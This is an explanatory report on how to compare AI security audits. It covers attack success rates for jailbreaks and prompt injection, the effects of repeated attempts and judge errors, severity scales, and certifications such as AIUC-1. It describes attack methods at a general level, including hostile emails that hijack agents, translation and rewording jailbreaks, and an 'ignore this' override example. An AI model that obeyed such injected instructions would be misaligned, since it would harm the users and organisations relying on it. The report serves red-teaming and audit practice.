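Crosswalks are more dependable for finding gaps than for converting results. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) is a two-way crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents. The comparison identified eight priorities for possible additions to the standard, including rules on agents' identities and on containing agents while they run. A mistaken link does little harm here, because the people revising the standard will read both texts before they change anything. Finding no gap is less informative, because a risk may be linked to a requirement that covers only part of it. NIST staff check that the crosswalks in *Crosswalk Documents* represent NIST's AI Risk Management Framework accurately, but NIST warns that a listing doesn't imply that either document fully covers the other.

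Auditors can also use a crosswalk to avoid repeating work. Suppose an auditor has logged in with an agent's credentials and confirmed that the agent can't change the logs. If a second framework requires only that agents can't delete log entries, the same evidence is enough, provided the system hasn't changed. If the second framework requires that only an administrator can alter the logs, the auditor still has to test the other accounts. A crosswalk that only links the two requirements doesn't show whether more testing is needed.

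An auditor can make later translation easier by describing each attack in plain words, including the email, the tools and the permissions involved. Readers can then classify the finding themselves, even under a framework that didn't exist when the auditor wrote the report.

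## Can test scores from two auditors be compared?

A reader can classify a plainly described attack under any framework, but a percentage is harder to reuse. Suppose one supplier's auditor reports that attackers achieved 4% of their goals against its product, and another supplier's auditor reports 12%. A hospital choosing between the products wants to know which would be harder to attack in use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that any answer is a claim about attacks nobody has tried yet, and that the two percentages support it only if they estimate comparable things and estimate them well.

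### What the percentage estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates a probability that nobody can observe directly. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this probability has a definite value only when the tester specifies what counts as success, which population of goals the test samples from, and what access and resources the attacker has. An ordinary threat model might specify only that the attacker can email the agent. Theirs must also include the mix of goals, because an agent may resist requests for money and still leak addresses.

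Testers also use the term ASR for different quantities. *AttackEval* (2026) defines ASR as the share of malicious prompts that get past a filter, whatever the model does with them afterwards. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines it as the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. That paper has a separate measure, Success@N, for cases in which at least one of N attempts works.

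Suppose an auditor sends 100 hostile emails to the agent that answers customers' mail, five for each of 20 goals. A filter lets 60 through. The agent obeys 10 of them, which together achieve eight of the goals. The auditor could report an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, 10% or 40%.

The attack goals must also be worth preventing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A security auditor would make the same mistake by counting an attack as successful because the mail agent told a stranger the company's opening hours.

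Even within one report, rates for different kinds of attack may not be comparable. If 30% of attacks on customer data succeed against an agent and 10% of attacks on payments do, the auditor may simply have written better attacks on customer data. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets were representative samples of real attacks.

### The effect of trying again

In the earlier example, making ten attempts per goal instead of one raised the mail agent's score from 10% to 65%. In general, if each of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If each attempt against a system has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal, the system's ASR is 2% with one attempt per goal and about 64% with fifty.

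CAISI's repeated tests showed that the formula fails for an average over goals of unequal difficulty. In an extreme case, attacks on a second system always succeed for two goals out of 100 and never for the other 98. Its ASR is also 2% with one attempt, but it stays at 2% with fifty. Its owner has two specific weaknesses to repair, rather than the first system's small weakness on every goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this. They put 100 malicious requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, collecting 49 answers per request under each. About 20% of single attempts succeeded under almost all the settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also made some that had almost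 never worked succeed occasionally, which is enough for an attacker with 49 attempts.

They then re-examined a published comparison in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established rival. For each request, Huang's team sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and used a scoring model to choose the one most likely to count as a success. The rival method refined a piece of text to add to the request over 500 steps, but sampled only one answer at the end. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 texts that the rival method produced.

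Repeating a plain request can succeed nearly as often as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put the 160 requests from Chu's study, undisguised, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 60%. The 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different judges, and many of the requests were tame, which raises both figures. The experiment shows the effect of repetition, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the results don't indicate how secure current models are. An auditor who reports the best of 50 attempts should also report how often the plain requests would have succeeded in 50 attempts.

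In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of two jailbreak methods reversed when both had the same limit on answers from the model. Against the model Vicuna, a method that keeps rewording the request achieved 64% of its goals with up to 25 answers, while a method based on a fictional story achieved 32% with one. When both had at most five answers, the rewording method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

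### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two auditors test the same goals with the same number of attempts, someone or something must decide which attacks worked. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of a judge's mistakes as

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. E(ASR) is the attack success rate that the test will show on average.

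In their example, two systems are equally weak, with α = 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Reporting the judge's 80% accuracy wouldn't warn the reader, because it is the same for both systems.

Judge errors distort the scores of secure systems most. Suppose 2% of attacks on a system succeed, and the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 5% of the failed ones as successes. The measured attack success rate would be 6.7% on average (1.8% + 4.9%), and almost three-quarters of the reported successes would be false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a system that resists every attack will still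 score about 39% with fifty attempts per goal.

An auditor who knows both error rates can correct a single-attempt score by rearranging the formula to α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. But people must first label a sample of answers from each system, because the error rates may differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it a higher one (64% against 36%).

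Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attack methods, three small models and 50 requests. The simplest judge looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. The others were a trained classifier and a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which rated how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and translated the answers back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help an attacker.

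The language model counted 37% of the story-based attacks as successes, while the classifier counted none, so the language model was not always the strictest judge. Without independent labels, nobody can tell which judge was wrong.

Averaging their results over the eight attack methods gives a more encouraging picture for buyers.

| Model tested | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
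| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |

Every judge ranks the three models in the same order, so a buyer who got all three scores from one auditor would have seen the same ranking whichever judge the auditor used. This was a small experiment, though, and the researchers didn't repeat it. Scores from different auditors could easily mislead a buyer. If one auditor had tested Llama 2 with the phrase search and another had tested Vicuna with the classifier, Vicuna would have looked much safer, at 28% against Llama 2's 45%.

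The researchers also asked Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The phrase search found at least one success for every request, while Qwen3-30B found one for half of them. One researcher who read the answers informally found one for about 42%. So repetition can get past refusals, but an inaccurate judging method can more than double the apparent success rate.

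### Better judges

Automated judges can agree well with people. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), three experts labelled 300 records of prompt injection tests, and a language model's verdicts matched the majority label in 91% to 93% of cases, depending on the type of attack (kappa 0.78 to 0.85). This is good enough to distinguish a system that usually resists attacks from one that usually doesn't, but it may not be enough to distinguish attack success rates of 2% and 6%, because the judge and the experts disagreed on 7% to 9% of records.

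An auditor testing an agent can often avoid the problem by checking its actions instead of its text. For example, the mail log shows whether the merger files went to an outside address. The tests in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) check the agent's tool calls and sent emails wherever possible. When the outcome is free text, a language model answers one yes-or-no question about the relevant passage, such as the body of an email, and the test uses the majority of three answers. The model isn't told which model wrote the passage, which should reduce any bias towards models like itself.

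Auditors also need a rule for tests that malfunction. *Beyond Instruction Override* counts a crashed check as false, which will usually favour the agent. *MetaPI* (2026), a system for building injection tests, instead lists reasons why a run may have no usable verdict. If 20 of 100 runs crash and eight attacks succeed in the rest, the attack success rate is 8% when the auditor counts the crashed runs as resisted and 10% when the auditor leaves them out.

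### What a clean result means

If an auditor tries 100 attacks and none succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a 3% rate, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An attacker with 50 tries at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate still compatible |
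|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Two reports of "no successful attacks" can thus provide very different amounts of evidence. The limits in the table also assume that the judge detects every successful attack. If it detected only 80% of them (a TPR of 80%), the limit for 100 attempts would rise from 3% to nearly 4%.

The limit also depends on the attacks being independent. A hundred versions of one email are closer to one attack than to a hundred, because an agent that has learned to recognise the email will resist them all. The limit doesn't cover kinds of attack that the auditor didn't sample, such as the new ones that CAISI's red teamers wrote for an agent that had resisted most older attacks.

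Chance also affects results that aren't clean. If 10 of 100 independent attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 18%, so a competing system that lets 15 of 100 succeed may be no weaker.

### What red-teaming tools leave open

Many auditors use ready-made software to run attacks and score the answers. CSET surveyed 23 such tools. Eighteen could test a system directly, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. More than half used AI to judge the answers. None had a built-in way for people to score answers, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI judges were, so an auditor using one would have had to measure its error rates separately. The sample came from contacts among red teamers and may not represent everything on the market.

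Knowing which tool an auditor used may not tell you much about the test. CSET distinguishes tools with a fixed set of attacks, such as NVIDIA's Garak, from test harnesses such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. A harness is software for running tests, but the testers supply their own attacks and often their own scoring code, so two auditors who both report using Inspect may have run entirely different tests. Their tests would be more alike if they used the same version of a fixed set of attacks, but such a set can't adapt to the system's answers and becomes outdated unless someone maintains it.

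Tools also differ in what they save. Some produce a full log of prompts and answers, and many produce summary statistics. CSET warns that a summary hides the variation between prompts and prevents anyone from checking it, which is a particular problem when an AI judge produced the verdicts.

### Laboratories' unlike figures

AI developers publish security results for their own models, and buyers compare them. VentureBeat compared results for Anthropic and OpenAI models from late 2025 and earlier in a table. The row on prompt injection contains these figures.

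| Model | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96%, or 99.4% with extra safeguards | Attacks prevented during tool use, from Anthropic's own tests |
| GPT-5 | About 20% | Attacks that succeeded in a test by Fujitsu |
| o3 and o4-mini | 0.86 | OpenAI's score for how the models handle conflicts between instructions of different rank |
| o1 | "Higher ASR than GPT-4o" | A comparison without a number |

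Anthropic and Fujitsu used different attacks, so we can't subtract 96% from 100% and conclude that attacks succeed five times as often against GPT-5. VentureBeat notes that the metrics and methods differ, but still takes the gap as a sign that Anthropic has hardened its models against attacks hidden in tool outputs. That may be true, but the gap is poor evidence for it. The same article has better evidence from a single benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, where the ASR was 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1.

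The article also gives 4.7% as the result of a different Gray Swan test, in which an attacker that learns from its failures had one attempt at Opus 4.5 in a coding environment. The repeated figure could be a coincidence or a mix-up. The ASR was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. When the same model was operating a computer, 200 attempts produced no successes.

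OpenAI's figures for o1 were 5% and 6%, but they came from single jailbreak attempts to obtain malicious code and harmful text, not from tests of hidden instructions. They therefore can't be soundly compared with either 4.7% or 63.0%. A buyer who compared them with 4.7% would think the models about equal, and one who compared them with 63.0% would think o1 far safer.

One tester can avoid many of these problems by testing several models in the same way. The non-profit FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is a sensible unit because it includes the repeated attempts an attacker has to pay for. The measured cost still depends on the testers' skill, since a more skilled team might find a cheaper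 jailbreak. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, is developing a shared set of jailbreaks as auditable code, so that different testers can regenerate the same attacks and check them.

### Severity scores

An ASR counts every success equally, so many reports also rate how serious each finding is. For ordinary software flaws, the usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, owns it, and version 4.0 is the latest, according to the security-testing company Intigriti. An assessor answers fixed questions about how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much that would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 4.0, the assessor rates harm to other connected systems separately. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9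 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

OWASP is developing an extension for AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Ken Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift, because an agent with tools and memory can do more damage with the same flaw:

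uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is true. *M* is 1 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

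Suppose the mail agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a working demonstration. One assessor might reasonably give it an *F* of 4.5. A colleague who rates four of the factors half a point higher would get 6.5. The table shows how these judgements affect their scores.

| Sum of factors | Mitigations | AIVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Strong | 5.2 | Medium |
| 4.5 | Partial | 6.4 | Medium |
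| 6.5 | Partial | 7.1 | High |
| 4.5 | Weak | 7.7 | High |
| 6.5 | Weak | 8.5 | High |

The choice of *M* matters most. With strong mitigations, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 gets only 6.7, which is medium, and with partial mitigations it gets at most 8.3. A finding can be critical only if the assessor judges the mitigations weak or missing. OWASP recommends that assessors assume this by default unless they can demonstrate that the mitigations work, which should make scores more consistent. It also describes the minimum *M* of 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and that has yet to be calibrated against real deployments.

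OWASP warns that AIVSS scores rank flaws but don't measure how far apart they are, so nobody should average them, and small differences within a severity band don't matter. It considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses a boundary between bands. But for a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and weak mitigations, two auditors who disagreed by half a step on each of two factors would produce scores almost that far apart. OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores, though both use the same severity bands. A report should therefore always name the scale, because "High, 7.1" could mean either.

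Jailbreaks have their own severity scales. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, which adds up four ratings: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The result is a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the level at their discretion but not lower it, so two assessors who give identical ratings can publish different levels.

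A jailbreak's level can also change over time, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today it would be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Two auditors who rate the same jailbreak a year apart could therefore give it different levels and both be right.

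There was no agreed scale when Anthropic wrote its draft. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed one modelled on CVSS, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would help people see where they disagree. Gleave, who leads the outside tester FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to testers like his but contest the severity of their findings. Testers benefit from serious findings and companies from minor ones, so a rating from either deserves some caution.

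### Finding flaws and measuring them

Many red teamers would reply that they are not trying to measure anything. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the company can repair it without knowing whether the attack works 5% or 50% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and their argument applies only when someone uses success rates to compare systems or methods.

Companies publish their attack success rates (ASRs), and CSET describes summary figures as a main feature of most red-teaming reports. The better auditors are at finding flaws, the more misleading their rates become in a comparison. A skilled team concentrates on whichever attacks seem to be working, so its client may get an ASR of 40%, while a competitor that ran an old set of attacks gets 5%. The client with the higher rate probably learned more about its own product.

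An auditor can both measure an attack success rate (ASR) and search for new weaknesses if the report keeps the two separate. One part of the test would measure the ASR using a fixed sample of goals, a fixed number of attempts and a judge checked for accuracy. In the other part, testers would attack however they liked and report what they found, without a percentage.

Auditors can get comparable results without running identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic language in Canada, where a tester needs different procedures for English and French but the same definition of toxicity. Running the same test on two versions of a model can also give results that aren't comparable, if the developer trained the newer version on the test questions.

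If several auditors tested the same frozen system to see whether they agree, each would have to repeat the test. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether differences in their results came from the auditors or from the model's randomness.

### What a report must state

For readers to compare its scores with another auditor's, a report needs to state at least:

- **The system:** the model version, its instructions and settings, the tools it could use and the defences that were active.
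- **The goals:** what they were, how the auditor chose them and why achieving them would be harmful.
- **The attacker:** what access and knowledge the testers had, where their attacks came from, and whether they adapted them to the system's answers.
- **The effort:** the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and any other models or computing power that the attacks used.
- **The count:** whether the ASR is a share of attempts or of goals, with results for one attempt and for several larger numbers.
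- **The baseline:** how often plain requests succeeded with the same number of attempts.
- **The judge:** the definition of success, the judge's version and instructions, and its true and false positive rates for the system tested.
- **The uncertainty:** the raw numbers behind each percentage, how many runs the auditor excluded, and how much the result changed when the auditor repeated the whole test.
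- **The severity scale:** its name and version, with the rating for each factor and not only the final score.

Much of this is easy to record automatically. *MetaPI* stores each result under a code calculated from the attack, the defence, the system's instructions, the number of steps allowed and every model that could affect the outcome. If any of these changes, the code changes too, so it is obvious when two results come from different tests.

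A log of every attempt would be the most valuable addition. With logs from both suppliers, an expert working for the hospital could count only the first five attempts at each goal and have a single judge score all the answers again. This would remove two large sources of difference, as long as neither auditor had changed tactics because it expected to make more attempts later. It wouldn't correct for differences in the auditors' goals or skill. Without the logs, the expert would often have to test both products again, much as Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

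## What does a certificate vouch for, and can two certificates be compared?

A supplier is more likely to send the hospital a certificate than a log of every attack. A certificate condenses an audit into the statement that something met a set of requirements. The hospital first has to find out what was certified, which may be the way the supplier manages AI, one of the supplier's agents, or a member of its staff.

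### Five documents a buyer may see

| Document | What the examiner looks at | Criteria | Examiner | Period | Who oversees the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | ISO's requirements for an AI management system | Certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | A national accreditation body |
| SOC 2 report | An organisation's controls over a service | Criteria from the US accountants' institute | Accounting firm | One date, or a past period | The accounting profession |
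| STAR entry | An organisation's controls for AI | AI Controls Matrix | The organisation itself, or an outside auditor | Depends on the level | Depends on the level |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the controls around it | 51 requirements (July 2026) | Outside auditor for controls, AIUC for tests | A year, with quarterly tests | AIUC |
| EXIN AI Security Professional | A person's knowledge | Exam based on the OWASP AI Exchange | EXIN | Badge shows the date of award | No auditor involved |

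ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the organisation operates it effectively. The auditor may read the organisation's own test results, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate for a product.

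An organisation can certify only part of its business, so the hospital should read the scope on the certificate. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left out any others in the standard's reference list. Two companies certified to the same standard may have chosen different scopes and different controls.

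A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. National accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier is competent. The British certifier BSI, for example, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies.

SOC 2 is a type of attestation report, so strictly speaking no organisation is "SOC 2 certified". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. It has also partnered with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the organisation may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a past period, usually several months.

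Because each organisation describes its own controls, two SOC 2 reports may have few controls in common. But a Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any failures, which makes it more informative than a certificate. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, fall outside SOC 2's scope. The hospital could receive an excellent report on a supplier's passwords, backups and staff access, and still not know whether a hostile email would hijack the agent.

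The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix and a public register, STAR, of organisations that have been assessed. At the lowest level of STAR, an organisation assesses itself by questionnaire. Higher levels add an outside audit, so a buyer needs to know which level an organisation has reached. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* give auditors concrete steps. For a control on legal and contractual requirements, the auditor works out which laws apply, reviews the licences for training datasets and the contracts with data suppliers, and confirms that records of past audits include what the organisation did about the findings. Two auditors could repeat these checks and agree, but the checks don't involve testing a system by attacking it.

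OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free security guide separate from the top-ten lists, advertises the "First and only AI security certification" on its home page. The exam, which certifies people rather than systems, was launched by the Dutch exam institute EXIN in September 2026 and has 40 questions and a pass mark of 65%. EXIN's *Your AI systems will be assessed. Can your team prove they’re qualified?* says that EXIN developed the certification independently and that OWASP does not endorse certification providers. The same page mentions a rival certification from ISACA, a professional association, so "only" is hard to defend. A supplier with certified staff has people who know the subject, but the exam isn't evidence about any product they build.

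### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the hospital's question, because certification includes attacks on a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC submitted the full list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The submission, *Response to Consultation*, lists 51 active requirements in six domains.

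| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach |
| B. Security | 10 | Have third parties test resistance to attack |
| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Log the system's activity |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

A reader interested only in attackers won't find everything relevant in domain B, because limits on an agent's tools come under reliability and limits on its data come under data and privacy. Domain C includes angry responses and offensive content, which raises the familiar problem of mixing security with content safety.

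Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls as "shoulds" and "mays". To restrict unsafe tool calls, a vendor should allow only approved tools, cap the rate and value of transactions, and record each call. Human approval of sensitive actions is a "may", which AIUC also calls supplemental. A certified email assistant could therefore send files without asking anyone. Logs that reveal tampering are another "may", although the six agencies' guidance on agents recommended denying agents write access to logs. Some whole requirements are also optional, including the one for mechanisms that let users pause or stop the system.

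Certification starts with the vendor choosing an agent. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm to offer the certification, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest. That is sensible, but a vendor that wanted an easy certificate would have reason to start with the safest.

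The next step is to find and fix gaps. Schellman says AIUC's own team does this with the vendor, while *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from the audit firm Sensiba, describes the auditor as collecting evidence and identifying gaps. AIUC then tests the agent for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures, using thousands of adversarial scenarios according to Schellman. The vendor fixes any failures before the final audit. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

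According to Sensiba, the outside auditor examines evidence that the controls exist and work, including production code, configuration and logs. The auditor writes a report, and AIUC reviews it and issues the certificate.

AIUC uses the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund to show how the two kinds of evidence fit together. The auditor would look at the settings that restrict the agent to approved payment tools, the limits on transactions, and the records of past calls. A separate test would try to make the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. Both are needed because a review of the settings might overlook a mistake, and a test might miss the one tool that lacks a limit.

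AIUC also accredits the auditors, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. A certifier's credentials are therefore easy to misread. For example, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI for AIUC-1. These accreditations are good evidence that BSI can audit a management system, but none of the three bodies that granted them oversees AIUC-1.

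AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Is there a pass mark?

AIUC's July 2026 requirements and controls set no maximum attack success rate. A vendor should have the agent tested for resistance to attack at least quarterly, record the methods and outcomes, and assign owners and deadlines for repairs. A vendor could do all of this whether attacks on its agent still succeed 1% or 10% of the time. The nearest thing to a threshold is AIUC's example of a change that needs formal approval, which is a 10% change in evaluation results.

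Any pass mark would have to come from AIUC's separate evidence list or its test procedure, so the hospital should ask for it in writing. AIUC would have little reason to object, since it advised the Financial Stability Board that the evidence for a high-risk system may include the test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results. Sensiba says certified organisations receive the results of the technical evaluation with the certificate, so the supplier should already have them.

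Two AIUC-1 certificates are easier to compare than two reports from unrelated red teams, because AIUC tests every agent itself. This removes many of the differences in skill and judging that make success rates hard to compare. But the scope of several tests follows the vendor's own list of risks, so a payments agent and a mail agent may face different attacks. AIUC also suggests that vendors draw on NIST's taxonomy for the attack tests, but it names the superseded edition, so a vendor may have used either that edition or the current one.

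AIUC updates the standard quarterly, according to Sensiba, and it merged two requirements into others in early 2026. To compare two certificates, a buyer needs to know which release of the standard applies to each, which optional requirements each vendor selected, and the test results behind each certificate.

### One product with ISO/IEC 42001, another with AIUC-1

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two agents that read patients' email and move their appointments. One comes from Alder, a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The other comes from Birch and is itself certified to AIUC-1.

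Alder's auditor confirmed that the company assesses the risk of prompt injection, has given somebody responsibility for it and reviews it every year. In Alder's own tests, instructions hidden in an email worked in 30% of attempts. The managers recorded this and accepted the risk, because the agent could then only move appointments and staff could easily move them back. This can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate doesn't imply that Alder's agent would pass AIUC's tests. Schellman expects companies with a mature management system to need more work on technical safeguards before they can get AIUC-1.

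Birch's agent has faced thousands of attacks, and an auditor has looked at its code and logs. But Birch also sells the hospital an agent that drafts letters to patients, which nobody outside the company has tested. AIUC-1 makes a quality management system optional, so the certificate doesn't show that Birch would handle the letter agent with the same care. Sensiba confirms that a company doesn't need ISO/IEC 42001 to get AIUC-1.

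Some evidence could serve for both certificates. AIUC-1's accountability domain covers change approval, supplier checks and regular internal reviews, which a management system would normally include. In the terms of NIST's set relationships, the two standards overlap.

The hospital therefore can't rank the products by their certificates. If its main worry is a hijacked mail agent, Birch has offered more relevant evidence, provided AIUC tested the version and tools the hospital will use. Alder can narrow the gap by sharing its test results, though a 30% result would probably not help.

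Even Birch's evidence doesn't cover the hospital's own installation, where the agent will have access to different mailboxes and records. BSI advertises the certification as a way to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in companies. AIUC is more careful, and told the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety and that provider-level certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured. The hospital would still have to check the agent's permissions after connecting it, and ideally test it with hostile emails.

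### Why a certificate ages

AIUC lists changes that should prompt an organisation to reassess a system, including a new model version, different instructions, an added tool, wider permissions and a change of hosting. If Birch replaced its model the day after a quarterly test, the agent could run for almost three months with an unchanged certificate before AIUC attacked it again, unless Birch arranged an earlier test.

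The evidence in a SOC 2 report is already old when the report is issued. If a report covering January to June is signed in August and the hospital reads it in December, its most recent evidence is at least five months old. ISO/IEC 42001 checks can be a year apart, but they cover the company's management system, which should change more slowly. When Alder gives its agent access to patient records, its reason for accepting a 30% success rate no longer holds. The management system should make Alder notice this, and the auditor can check at the next visit whether Alder did.

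Systems that never change also become easier to attack as attackers learn. CAISI's red teamers showed this with new attacks they wrote for one agent.

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts, and called for organisations to replace a "one and done" security model with continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, contains the proof, which establishes a narrower result than the one NIST announced.

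Vassilev adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He starts with a policy that blocks some prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one, for example by adding a question about the weather and telling the model to ignore it. He also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement about the blocked prompts only with a valid proof.

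The argument then concerns one kind of statement: "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a blocked prompt.

1. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
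3. This search program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed number for its instructions. When *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. It would then have output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

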